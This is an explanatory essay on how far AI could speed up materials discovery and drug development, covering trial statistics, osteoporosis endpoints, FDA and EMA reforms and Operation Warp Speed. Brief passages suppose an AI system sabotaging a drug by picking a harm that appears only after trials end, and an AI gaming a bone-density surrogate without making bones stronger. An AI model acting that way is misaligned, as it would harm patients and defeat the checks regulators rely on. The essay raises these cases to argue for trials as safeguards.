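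The critics also found a problem with the AI's predictions, which gave each element its own positions in the crystal. In practice, two metals often share positions at random, and the result is frequently a material that chemists already know. The critics thought this applied to about two-thirds of the claimed successes. The robots had quickly made something in most cases, but the A-Lab was much worse at identifying what they had made.

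King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that machines can already do the individual parts of science and that the difficulty is in combining them. The A-Lab fits this quite well, since it combined prediction, synthesis and measurement, and a weakness in one step was enough to spoil the result. An expert checking the X-ray patterns could have caught the mistakes, but the laboratory would then have run only as fast as the expert could work.

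Later confirmations have been modest. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, asked their system, MatterGen, for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made one of its suggestions, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured 169, which is reasonably close. But the metals shared positions in this crystal too, and the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt has argued that the compound was first described in 1972 and was already in MatterGen's training data.

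People also used to cite *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, as evidence that AI speeds up materials research. It claimed that scientists in a large company's laboratory discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents when they had an AI tool. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the source of the data or the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The figures still turn up in arguments about AI and science, but they are not reliable evidence.

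Scaling up would take years even if the predictions were perfect. Suppose it takes 2 years to find a battery material and 10 to learn to make it by the tonne, build it into cells and show that the cells last. If AI finds the material ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 10.2, a smaller gain than in the drug example.

Thinking time is rarely easy to separate from the rest of the wait. John Goodenough's group at Oxford reported in 1980 that lithium cobalt oxide made a good battery electrode, and Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion batteries in 1991. Part of those eleven years went into finding a safe carbon electrode to pair with it, and better thinking might have shortened that search. The rest went into making cells that were reliable and cheap enough to sell.

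## Clinical trials and drug regulators as check and bottleneck

Human trials take up seven of the twelve years in the drug programme above, so AI could greatly speed up drug development only if trials became shorter. But trials are also how doctors find out that a drug is useless or harmful, which matters more when the designer is an AI system that nobody fully trusts. Because a trial records what happens to patients, it can reveal a subtle mistake that people checking the system's reasoning might miss.

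### What trials are for

In an early 2026 interview, Amodei guessed that trials might take about a year once AI got better at designing drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, who has a PhD in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project to promote more and faster trials, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She thinks he confuses a trial's success rate with its speed.

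The success rate is the chance that a drug entering trials turns out to be safe and effective. Speed refers to how long the trial takes. Researchers have to recruit patients at many hospitals, ship the drug to them, satisfy regulators and wait for the drug to act, and most of this takes as long for an excellent drug as for a useless one.

Teslo disagrees that trials would become a formality if nearly every drug worked, because trials have two functions. Validation, the main purpose of Phase III, confirms that a drug works and is safe. Learning, the main purpose of small early trials, shows how the drug behaves in the human body and how the disease responds. AI systems for drug development train mostly on data from cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. Teslo thinks these systems won't predict trial results with near certainty until they have much more data from early trials,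 so progress still depends on how fast trials can run.

Her companion essay, *Clinic-in-the-Loop* (2026), uses the history of CAR-T therapy as an example. The first versions killed tumour cells very well in the laboratory but did little lasting good in patients. Researchers ran small trials, usually with fewer than ten patients, and counted the engineered cells in the patients' blood. They found that the cells could recognise and kill the cancer but soon disappeared. Immune cells of this kind need a second signal to keep working, and the early designs supplied only one.

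When researchers at the University of Pennsylvania added the second signal, the cells multiplied more than a thousandfold in patients and lasted for months. In the trial that led to the first approval, in 2017, 82 percent of patients with a relapsed childhood leukaemia went into complete remission. Five-year survival was 55 to 60 percent, compared with 10 to 20 percent before.

This history partly supports Amodei too. Immunologists had known about the second signal for decades, so a better designer might have included it from the start and saved several years. But the researchers did not expect such a small dose of cells to work so well, and they learned that it did only by treating a patient.

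### Why strong drugs need smaller trials

The statistics support Amodei's claim that much better drugs would need much smaller trials. He says the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months.

Take a trial that gives half of its patients the drug and counts events, such as deaths or fractures. The hazard ratio (HR) is the rate of events among treated patients divided by the rate among untreated ones, so a ratio of 0.7 means that the drug cuts the rate by 30 percent. The trial needs roughly this many events:

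events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln HR)²

ln HR is the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false positive to 5 percent. The 1.28 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists, at 90 percent. The 4 comes from the variance of the estimated logarithm, which is about 4 divided by the number of events.

A trial needs about 330 events to detect a hazard ratio of 0.7 and about 29 to detect one of 0.3. The number of patients needed depends on how common the events are. The table shows this number if half of the untreated patients have an event during the trial, as in an aggressive cancer, and if only 3 percent do.

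| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Patients, if half of the untreated have an event | Patients, if 3 percent do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3,783 | 7,800 | 133,000 |
| 0.7 | 330 | 750 | 12,900 |
| 0.5 | 87 | 220 | 3,900 |
| 0.3 | 29 | 84 | 1,500 |

A trial of 84 patients could be enough to show that a drug cuts deaths from an aggressive cancer by 70 percent, though the sample-size formula is less accurate when so few patients die. The statistician John D. Cook points out that enormous trials are rational for companies that expect only small improvements. Trials can also end early when interim results show an overwhelming benefit, and the FDA has faster tracks for promising drugs.

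In the last column, a trial of an excellent drug still needs about 1,500 patients. It also takes as long as the other trials, because the table assumes the same follow-up for every drug.

### What does not shrink

A more effective drug does not make rare harms easier to find. If a harm strikes a fraction p of patients, the chance that none of n treated patients suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To rule out with 95 percent confidence a harm that strikes one patient in 10,000, researchers therefore have to treat about 30,000 people without seeing a case.

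The cancer trial with 84 patients would give the drug to 42 of them. If none of the 42 had liver failure, the true rate could still be nearly 7 percent. People with an aggressive cancer might reasonably accept that uncertainty, but it would be unacceptable for a pill that healthy people take for decades. If 10 million people took the pill, even a fatal reaction in one in 10,000 would kill 1,000 of them.

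Diseases that develop slowly are the other problem. Suppose a pill prevents 70 percent of dementia cases, and that one person in 1,000 in their early sixties develops dementia each year. The 29 cases a trial needs would take about 45,000 person-years of follow-up to appear. Enrolling 45,000 people for one year might not work, because dementia starts to damage the brain a decade or more before symptoms, and the people who fall ill within that year may be the ones the pill can no longer help. Researchers would have to follow healthier people for much longer, however many they enrolled.

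A reader of Asimov Press, which published Teslo's essay, objected that none of this would matter for a miracle drug. If every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy by every measure after a few months, nobody would need a 15-year study. This is convincing about benefit, at least for people who are already ill. But a drug can slowly damage an artery while the patient feels completely well for a year, so the first few months would provide much less evidence of late harm.

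AI could shorten some of the work around a trial. Rob DiCicco, who works for an organisation that helps drug companies collaborate on trials, says in *The clinical trial enterprise* that recruiting patients is the main bottleneck. Trials also became more demanding between 2001 and 2020, with 215 percent more endpoints and 140 percent more procedures. He thinks AI could help most by simplifying trial designs, so that more people qualify and fewer drop out.

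*AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Formation Bio, a company that buys promising drugs and runs their trials, claims AI can save as much as half of a trial's time. The savings come from recruitment, regulatory filings and analysis, while the treatment period stays the same length. Suppose a Phase III trial takes 26 months, including 12 months of treatment for the last patient. Halving the other 14 months would shorten the trial to 19 months. Halving the whole trial would require cutting those 14 months to one.

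### Osteoporosis, where good candidates are not enough

Osteoporosis, which weakens bones mostly in women after menopause, is Teslo's main example of a disease where finding good drugs is not the problem. Researchers can imitate it in rats by removing their ovaries, and the rats' response to a drug reliably predicts how women will respond. Teslo says 83.7 percent of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8 percent across all diseases. Yet she counts only two candidates in late-stage development.

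She blames the trials. Fractures are uncommon even among women at high risk, and they depend on falls as well as bone strength, so a Phase III trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants, lasts three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. The table's figure of 12,900 patients, for a drug that prevents 30 percent of fractures, is in the middle of that range.

If a Phase III trial costs $750 million, companies spend $896 million on Phase III for each success at Teslo's success rate. An AI that designed only successful drugs would reduce this to $750 million. Cutting the cost of the trial to $100 million would reduce it to $119 million, even if the drugs got no better.

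Teslo's figures need some qualification. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, the industry data company GlobalData gives a similar success rate of 83 percent for postmenopausal osteoporosis, but only 67 percent for osteoporosis as a whole. GlobalData also counts more than 170 osteoporosis drugs in the pipeline, but that total covers every stage of development and includes some copies of existing drugs, so there could still be a shortage of new drugs in late trials.

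Expensive trials may not be the only reason for the shortage of new osteoporosis drugs. Older ones are cheap and work fairly well, so a new drug has to compete with them. The Institute for Progress's *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years* reports that fewer than 15 percent of patients who have had a fracture get any osteoporosis drug, and that romosozumab, approved in 2019, has sold poorly because of its price, the need for injections and a warning about heart risks. A company might hesitate to develop a new drug even if trials were cheap.

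Broader evidence suggests that slow trials put investors off. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted short-term surrogate endpoints in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23 percent. Blood cancers differ in other ways, such as being easier to sample, so faster trials probably don't explain the whole gap.

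If this is right, AI that designs better drugs without changing trials will help some patients much sooner than others. Money would go to diseases where trials produce results within months, and treatments for ageing, where results take decades, would lag. Amodei's one-year trial is plausible for an excellent drug against an aggressive cancer but much less plausible for one that prevents broken hips.

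### What a trial would miss in an AI-designed drug

A normal set of trials would very probably catch an AI-designed drug that didn't work, and it would also catch common toxicity. If a drug damaged the liver in one patient in 100, a trial that treated 1,500 people would see about 15 cases. At a rate of one in 1,000, the trial would have a 78 percent chance of seeing at least one case, but a single case might be mistaken for coincidence. At a rate of one in 10,000, the chance of seeing any would be 14 percent.

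Trials have missed serious harms in drugs designed by people. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In 2004 a Merck trial of about 2,600 people, testing whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel, found roughly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as with a placebo. The difference appeared only after 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug, but tens of millions of people had already taken it. A trial years earlier had shown more heart attacks with Vioxx than with naproxen, another painkiller, but Merck had argued that naproxen protected the heart.

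A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mainly when taken during a few weeks of early pregnancy. A trial that excluded pregnant women, as most trials do, could have enrolled a million people without detecting this harm.

AI would probably reduce the common harms first, so the remaining harms would more often be rare, delayed or limited to certain conditions. Approving more drugs could also expose patients to more hidden harms. The FDA approves about 50 drugs a year. If one in 50 had a serious hidden harm, one such drug would reach patients each year. With 500 approvals a year and the same rate of harm, ten such drugs would reach patients, and the people who monitor drugs after approval would have ten times as many new drugs to follow.

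Trials are a weaker check on sabotage than on honest mistakes. Harm from a mistake can appear at any time, including during the trial, but an AI system trying to get a harmful drug approved would choose a harm that appeared after the trial ended. That harm would then have to be detected through follow-up after approval.

### Reforms and their risks

In December 2025 the FDA accepted hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint for fractures in Phase III trials for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture (FDA, 2025). Companies can now measure how much density changes over 24 months instead of waiting for fractures. The Institute for Progress estimates that such trials would need 500 to 1,000 patients and cost less than $100 million. It also expects them to last less than 18 months, but the FDA's 24-month measure makes that impossible.

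It took twelve years to get this far, although doctors had measured bone density since the 1980s and nearly every osteoporosis trial had recorded it. A few academics, with about $2 million in total, had to collect data from about 15 companies. They ended up with data on 160,000 patients from 52 trials, according to UCSF, where one of them works. Finding old data and negotiating with its owners took longer than the science. AI might have helped clean the data, but it could not have made the companies share it.

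A surrogate measure can improve without patients benefiting. In the 1990s, researchers found that fluoride made the bones of people with osteoporosis denser without preventing fractures, because it changed the chemistry of bone and made it brittle. The Institute for Progress considers fluoride exceptional and says today's animal tests would catch a drug like it. But an AI system that optimises drugs for bone density might well find other ways to increase density without making bones stronger. Amodei has a similar worry about ageing, where he thinks the most important need may be reliable biological markers that nobody can game.

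Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib shows how clinical trials can act as a check. In a Phase II trial of 399 women, the highest dose raised bone density by 4.1 percent in the hip and 5.7 percent in the spine over 24 months, according to *Odanacatib, a New Drug for the Treatment of Osteoporosis*. The review *From disease to treatment* notes that the early trials showed no sign of off-target effects. Merck then ran a trial with more than 16,000 women. The drug prevented fractures but also increased the risk of strokes, so Merck abandoned it. *Beyond resorption-driven coupling* links the strokes to the role of the drug's target in blood vessel walls. The programme had lasted 12 years and cost about $1.6 billion in today's money.

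If 2 percent of the women on a placebo had a stroke and 2.6 percent of those on the drug did, a trial of 16,000 women, split evenly, would record 160 strokes against 208. Researchers would have about a 70 percent chance of recognising the difference as real. A bone density trial of 750 would record about 8 against 10, and they would have less than a 10 percent chance. Bone density would have correctly predicted the drug's effect on fractures, and the drug would probably have reached the market with its stroke risk undetected. Regulators could approve drugs on density and make companies follow tens of thousands of users afterwards, but those users would then bear the risk. *Novel bioactive compounds in the treatment of osteoporosis*, a review, still calls for trials large enough to measure fracture-related outcomes.

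In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review most Phase I trials before they start. In Australia, an ethics committee that includes scientific experts reviews most early trials, and researchers can then begin once they notify the regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial. Teslo wants the United States to do the same for most new small-molecule drugs and keep full FDA review for riskier ones, such as novel gene therapies. In informal interviews, people in the industry told her that Australian sites start dosing patients about twice as fast. Australia also allows more flexible manufacturing for small trials, while American manufacturing rules can add millions of dollars to a study of a few patients.

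Saving a year at this stage would shorten the 12-year programme to 11 years. The gain is larger for a treatment that needs several rounds of learning, as CAR-T did, because starting each of four rounds six months sooner would save two years. The risk is that one group of reviewers would have to catch what two groups now look for, possibly while AI companies sent them many more unfamiliar molecules. But a second review does not always help. In 2006 the antibody TGN1412 put six volunteers in a London trial into intensive care with organ failure, even though the British regulator had approved the trial.

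With simulated controls, a company compares its drug with records of past patients, so it needs a smaller placebo group or none. DiCicco sees this as a way to recruit fewer people, though not in every trial. But past patients may differ from present ones. Suppose 60 percent of the patients in an old database survived for a year, and today's care keeps 70 percent alive that long. A useless drug would then appear to save one patient in ten, and a larger trial would make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

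A safer version keeps the placebo group. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, endorsed a method from the company Unlearn in which AI predicts how each participant would do without the drug, and statisticians adjust the results for those predictions. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the real outcomes, the trial needs 25 percent fewer patients. The trial still assigns patients at random, so poor predictions shrink the trial less but don't make a useless drug look effective.

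Congress dropped the legal requirement for animal tests of new drugs in 2022, and in 2025 the FDA announced a plan to make them the exception within three to five years, starting with antibodies. Companies would rely more on human cells, miniature organs and computer models. The TGN1412 trial supports this plan, because monkeys had tolerated 500 times the dose that injured the volunteers, and tests on human cells later reproduced the reaction.

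Thalidomide is a reason for caution about replacing animal tests. The birth defects it causes in humans also appear in rabbits, though rarely in rats and mice. Researchers could not ethically look for such harm by giving an untested drug to pregnant women. Cell cultures cannot reproduce a whole pregnancy, and a computer model trained on known toxic effects may overlook a new one. For harms like these, dropping the animal test could remove the only check before patients take the drug.

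### Where regulators stand in late 2026

The American government took up several of these ideas in 2026, mostly as pilots. In June the FDA published *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), a set of actions covering development from the first application to the final trials. Operation TrialBlazer, a programme of the FDA's parent department, aims to cut six to twelve months from the time needed to start a first trial in people, according to BioSpace's *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs*. RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* describes a proposed pilot in which outside institutions would help companies develop and review the plans for such trials. The companies would still apply to the FDA, so the pilot would go only part of the way towards the Australian system.

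The FDA has also announced a faster application process for some early trials, and its acting commissioner said there was strong interest in it, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*. House members have told the agency to study a pilot of Australian-style notification, and the Senate has passed the FDA Modernization Act 3.0, which would write the changes to animal testing into regulation. For rare diseases, the FDA wants to accept evidence that is "fit for purpose", which should help where there are too few patients for a normal trial. It is taking comments until 11 December, and industry leaders want it to act on its promises, according to Legal 500's *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026).

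Much of the motive for TrialBlazer is competition, since American companies increasingly run their early trials in China and Australia. *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) questions whether TrialBlazer is enough to catch up with China. The plan does not directly shorten Phase III trials, which can take years, and their length is the main obstacle in osteoporosis.

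The FDA also keeps losing its leaders. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May after clashes with the White House, and the president later withdrew his nominee for the job because she lacked support in Congress. On 30 November the health secretary named Sara Brenner acting commissioner (The Straits Times, *Sara Brenner to take over as acting US FDA commissioner*, 2026). Some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of the presidential term (Gardner, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, 2026). Companies plan trials years ahead, so they may hesitate to rely on a pilot that the next commissioner could end.

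In Europe, the EMA assesses whether companies may sell a drug, but national authorities and ethics committees decide whether a trial can start. Since January 2025, every trial in the European Union has had to follow the same regulation, which lets a company send one application for all the countries involved. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would shorten the reviews of trial applications. The EMA can also recommend conditional approval based on early data when patients have no good alternative, provided the company completes its studies afterwards.

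In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA published a shared set of general, non-binding principles for using AI in drug development. Both agencies still require results from human trials before they approve an ordinary new drug, even if an AI system designed the drug and predicted the trial results exactly.

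## What Operation Warp Speed shows about compressing timelines

The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020 went from design to public use in eleven months, faster than any vaccine before them. Amodei cites them as evidence that a very good product can get through trials quickly. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for much of the work, had billions of dollars and a government that badly wanted it to succeed. AI had little to do with it, so it gives a fair idea of how much money and urgency alone can shorten development.

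### From launch to authorisation

The American company Moderna had the sequence for its vaccine by mid-January 2020, days after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus, according to the review *Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*. The vaccine used messenger RNA (mRNA), which cells read as instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike that the virus uses to enter cells. The immune system then learned to recognise the spike. Moderna gave its first volunteers a dose on 16 March.

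Two months later, on 15 May, the government announced Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments. The goal was 300 million vaccine doses, the first by January 2021. Officials chose 14 of more than 100 candidates and planned to narrow those to about seven, according to *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, a fact sheet from the Department of Health and Human Services.

Operation Warp Speed supported six vaccine candidates. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists the selection criteria. A candidate needed good early data, a realistic chance of starting Phase III trials between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

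Moderna and Pfizer, which worked with the German company BioNTech, both started Phase III trials on 27 July. The table's figures come from the reviews *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* and *COVID-19 vaccines for patients with cancer*, except for Pfizer's severe cases, which come from a third review, *COVID‐19*.

| | Pfizer and BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 43,548 | 30,420 |
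| Covid-19 cases, placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Covid-19 cases, vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| Severe cases, placebo group | 9 | 30 |
| Severe cases, vaccine group | 1 | 0 |
| FDA emergency authorisation | 11 December 2020 | 18 December 2020 |

The first two vaccines each prevented about 95 percent of cases. An emergency authorisation allows temporary use of an unlicensed product, and the FDA did not fully license Pfizer's vaccine until August 2021. The agency authorised a third vaccine, from Janssen, on 27 February 2021.

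The two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. The total was at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021).

### What the programme compressed

Vaccine developers normally finish one trial phase, study the results and then decide whether to pay for the next. Two companies told GAO that they do this partly to limit their losses, because the later phases are especially expensive. In 2020, developers overlapped the phases. Every company that had reached Phase III by January 2021 started it before completing Phase I. One company said it normally takes six months to review Phase II data before starting Phase III, but this time it took three weeks.

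At least half of the companies also started human trials before they had finished certain animal studies. They ran those studies alongside Phase I or relied on data from earlier vaccines that used the same technology. One company had more than ten earlier toxicology studies.

The biggest gamble was on manufacturing. Companies usually wait for good trial results before they scale up production, but Warp Speed paid them to do it during the trials. Five of the six had started commercial-scale production by January 2021. According to the HHS fact sheet, scaling up early increased "the financial risk, but not the product risk".

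Suppose a factory costs $500 million and the vaccine has a one in five chance of working. Building it before the trial results wastes $400 million on average, so a company that could wait a year probably would. For a government facing an epidemic that has closed half the economy, a year's wait costs far more than $400 million.

The government also ordered an initial 600 million doses in advance for an estimated $12.8 billion, or about $21 each. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but in July 2020 the government promised it $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses if the FDA allowed their use. This let Pfizer invest in production knowing it had a buyer.

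Finally, the six candidates used three different technologies, since six of the same type might all have failed for the same reason. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work was 88 percent. The precaution proved sensible. Sanofi and GSK had to rework their vaccine in December 2020 because it produced too weak a response in older people, and AstraZeneca never obtained American authorisation.

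Warp Speed mostly saved the time that projects normally spend waiting for a decision or for money. In 2018, for example, a vaccine against tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year, halved cases in a Phase II trial. Its Phase III trial did not begin until March 2024, after the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust agreed to pay for it. An AI system could not have shortened that delay by designing a better vaccine.

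### What it could not compress

The companies saved time without running smaller trials. Both trials in the table were more than ten times as large as a typical Phase III drug trial, and all six companies tested their vaccines on small groups before large ones.

An application for a full licence typically includes at least six months of safety data after the last dose, but the FDA accepted a median of two months for emergency use of COVID vaccines, reasoning that most adverse events appear within about six weeks. It also asked for safety data on more than 3,000 vaccinated people, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization*. Slides from the FDA (2020) show that some of its outside advisers thought two months was too short.

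Some harms appeared only after authorisation. Pfizer's vaccine caused about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses, too few for a trial of 43,548 people to measure. In April 2021 American health agencies recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine after six people developed a rare type of blood clot. The companies also offered their vaccines to trial participants who had received the placebo, which made a long-term blinded study impossible, according to the review *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*.

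Warp Speed also relied on existing science. Moderna could design its vaccine in days because others had spent about two decades on the difficult parts. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania showed in 2005 how to modify mRNA so that it provoked less inflammation. Researchers studied the spike proteins of coronaviruses after the SARS epidemic of 2003 and the appearance of MERS, a related disease, in 2012. By 2017 they had found that two small changes hold the spike in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which makes it a better target for antibodies. Drug makers had also learned to wrap RNA in tiny fat particles, and the FDA approved the first drug of that kind in 2018.

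HIV shows what happens without such groundwork. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Four decades and billions of dollars later there is still no licensed vaccine, because the virus mutates quickly and hides the parts that antibodies could attack. More intelligence might help a great deal with such problems, but Warp Speed does not show whether it would, because the program did not have to solve one.

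### Why a spreading epidemic made the trials quick

A vaccine trial has to wait for enough infections, just as the drug trials in the previous section had to wait for enough events. In Pfizer's trial, 162 of the 17,511 people in the placebo group fell ill, or 0.9 percent. The trial recorded 170 cases across both groups less than four months after it began. If the virus had been ten times rarer, the same trial would have recorded about 17 cases in that time, and Pfizer would have needed ten times as many participants or a much longer wait.

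The Phase II tuberculosis trial followed about 3,300 people for three years and found 39 cases. Tuberculosis infects far more people than most diseases, but it usually takes a long time to make them ill.

A vaccine trial can also fail to give a result if the epidemic fades before enough participants are infected. In May 2020, as infections in Britain were falling, Adrian Hill, one of the leaders of the Oxford vaccine project, said there was a 50 percent chance that its trial would give no result. The project added sites in Brazil and South Africa, where the virus was spreading fast. A few years earlier, the Zika epidemic had faded before researchers testing a vaccine could show whether it worked.

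The epidemic helped in other ways. Volunteers were easy to find, and Pfizer ran its trial at 152 sites, according to the review *From Bench to the Clinic*. Few diseases offer these conditions. A government could pay to enroll 16,000 women in an osteoporosis trial next month, but the hip fractures the trial needs to count would not happen any sooner.

### Whether two months would have been enough

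Amodei says that the mRNA vaccines took nine months to approve and "arguably should have been approved in ~2 months". The nine months run from Moderna's first injection to the December authorisations, so approval in two months would have meant an FDA decision in mid-May 2020.

By then Moderna had given its vaccine to 45 healthy adults aged 18 to 55, in three groups of 15 that received different doses (*Mini-Review Discussing the Reliability and Efficiency of COVID-19 Vaccines*). Early blood samples showed antibodies, but nobody knew what level would protect a person. The trial could not have shown protection directly, because at the infection rate in Pfizer's placebo group, 45 unvaccinated people would have had less than half a case between them on average. Results for people over 55, who were most likely to die of Covid, came later. So did the finding that three people on the highest dose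 had severe reactions, which helped Moderna choose a lower dose.

Good antibody results did not guarantee an effective vaccine. The German company CureVac also made an mRNA vaccine that looked promising in early trials, but it was only 48.2 percent effective in its large trial, according to the review *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19*. New variants may explain part of the shortfall, and CureVac used a low dose and unmodified mRNA. A regulator deciding on antibodies alone might well have authorised the vaccine.

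There was also a small chance that a vaccine would make the disease worse. That had happened in the 1960s with an experimental vaccine against RSV, a common lung infection. Vaccinated infants who caught the virus became much sicker than others, and two died. The FDA wanted at least five severe cases in the placebo group before a company applied, according to KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). It could then compare the two groups to see whether vaccination was making severe cases more common, which it had no evidence to judge in May.

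Amodei has a point about the harm caused by waiting. Covid had killed about 449,000 Americans by early February 2021, roughly 350,000 of them after the middle of May 2020. With enough doses, an effective vaccine in May would have saved a large share of those 350,000 people. But hardly any doses existed then, and even by the end of January 2021 companies had released only 63.7 million, about a third of what they were due to deliver by the end of March. One manufacturer told GAO that it waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within one week.

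Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers could have shown sooner whether the vaccine worked. Britain ran a study in 2021 that infected unvaccinated young adults, but only after months of preparing the virus and working out a safe dose. With that preparation already done, a trial in young people might take two or three months, though it would reveal little about the elderly.

Two months is more realistic for a vaccine that closely resembles a proven one. On 30 June 2022 the FDA asked manufacturers to update their Covid boosters for new variants, and it authorised the updated versions on 31 August. It relied on mouse tests of those exact versions and on human data from a similar booster and the original vaccines. By then hundreds of millions of people had received mRNA vaccines. If AI produced many variations on a few well-understood technologies, regulators might approve each one this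 quickly, but the first product of a new kind would still need its own large trial.

### Other crash programmes

Britain's RECOVERY trial cost a tiny fraction of what Warp Speed did and produced a life-saving result sooner. Oxford researchers began testing existing drugs on hospital patients with Covid in March 2020, with an initial grant of about £2 million. Doctors in about 175 hospitals entered patients through a short online form, a computer assigned the treatment at random, and the researchers used health service records to count deaths within 28 days.

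On 16 June, less than 100 days after the first patient joined, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid from the 1950s, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. They had already found that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were prescribing, did not help. But Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA found that only about 5 percent of the treatment groups in trials of Covid therapies worldwide were both randomised and large enough to give a reliable answer.

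RECOVERY was fast because it tested drugs that doctors already knew how to use, in a single national health system, and each patient's outcome was clear within a month. Its methods could be used to test many other hospital treatments, with or without AI.

The War on Cancer had much more money but much less scientific knowledge to build on. The National Cancer Act, which President Nixon signed in December 1971, authorised about $1.6 billion over three years, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by the country's bicentenary in 1976. Cancer death rates kept rising until 1991. In 1971 nobody knew which genes drive tumours, and Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues did not show until 1976 that healthy cells carry genes that can cause cancer when altered. The money helped pay for decades of such research, which eventually led to drugs like imatinib for leukaemia in 2001, 25 years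 after some campaigners had hoped to have a cure.

The swine flu vaccination of 1976 was quick and went badly. After a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of an unusual flu in February, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress made the government liable for injuries. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that affected roughly one extra person per 100,000 vaccinated. By the rule of three, researchers would have had to vaccinate about 300,000 people without a case to rule out a risk that small. Officials would have done better to make the vaccine, store it and wait to see whether the virus spread.

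The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years by pursuing uranium and plutonium at once, but physicists had already discovered fission in 1938.

A crash programme for an ordinary drug would save less time than these examples suggest. If two of the seven years of trials in the 12-year programme from earlier sections were gaps between phases, a government that removed those gaps and cut the year of regulatory review to a month would shorten the programme to about nine years, making it 1.3 times as fast.

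Governments also cannot run many programmes like this at once. Warp Speed committed about $3.3 billion per candidate, though much of that bought doses. At that rate, the $116 billion that businesses spent on pharmaceutical research in 2022 would have covered about 35 candidates. Regulators would also run short of attention, since the FDA was able to prioritise Covid vaccines partly by letting other work wait.

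### The cost in trust

Before any vaccine was ready, the FDA warned that the speed of development would increase public hesitancy, and that problems with these vaccines could damage confidence in vaccines generally. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020), who both worked in the FDA's vaccine office, made a similar case for two months of follow-up because they thought confidence would depend on how rigorous the criteria were.

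President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November, and the FDA's guidance made that unlikely. Pharmaceutical Executive reported that opposition from the administration had delayed the guidance for several weeks, while two officials quoted by KUNC denied that anyone had blocked it. In September nine vaccine makers publicly promised not to apply for authorization or approval until they had shown that their products were safe and effective.

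About four in five Americans eventually got at least one dose of a Covid vaccine, but fewer than one in four adults got the 2024–25 version. The speed of development was one reason for the drop, but many people also objected to mandates or had already had Covid, and protection against infection faded faster than officials had led them to expect.

The backlash extended to mRNA technology. In May 2025 the health department cancelled Moderna's contract to develop an mRNA vaccine against bird flu. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against upper-airway infections. That is partly true of mild infections, but the Covid vaccines protected much better against severe illness, which mattered more. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines long before 2020, so the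 cancellations might have happened even if the Covid vaccines had taken ten years to develop. Still, people who hope early cures will win public support for AI should expect some patients to distrust a drug because it arrived quickly.

### The 100 Days Mission and the Genesis Mission

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 backed in 2021 under Britain's presidency, is the most direct attempt to repeat the achievement of 2020. It aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of the start of a pandemic threat. Britain gave the first authorisation of a fully tested Covid vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's sequence.

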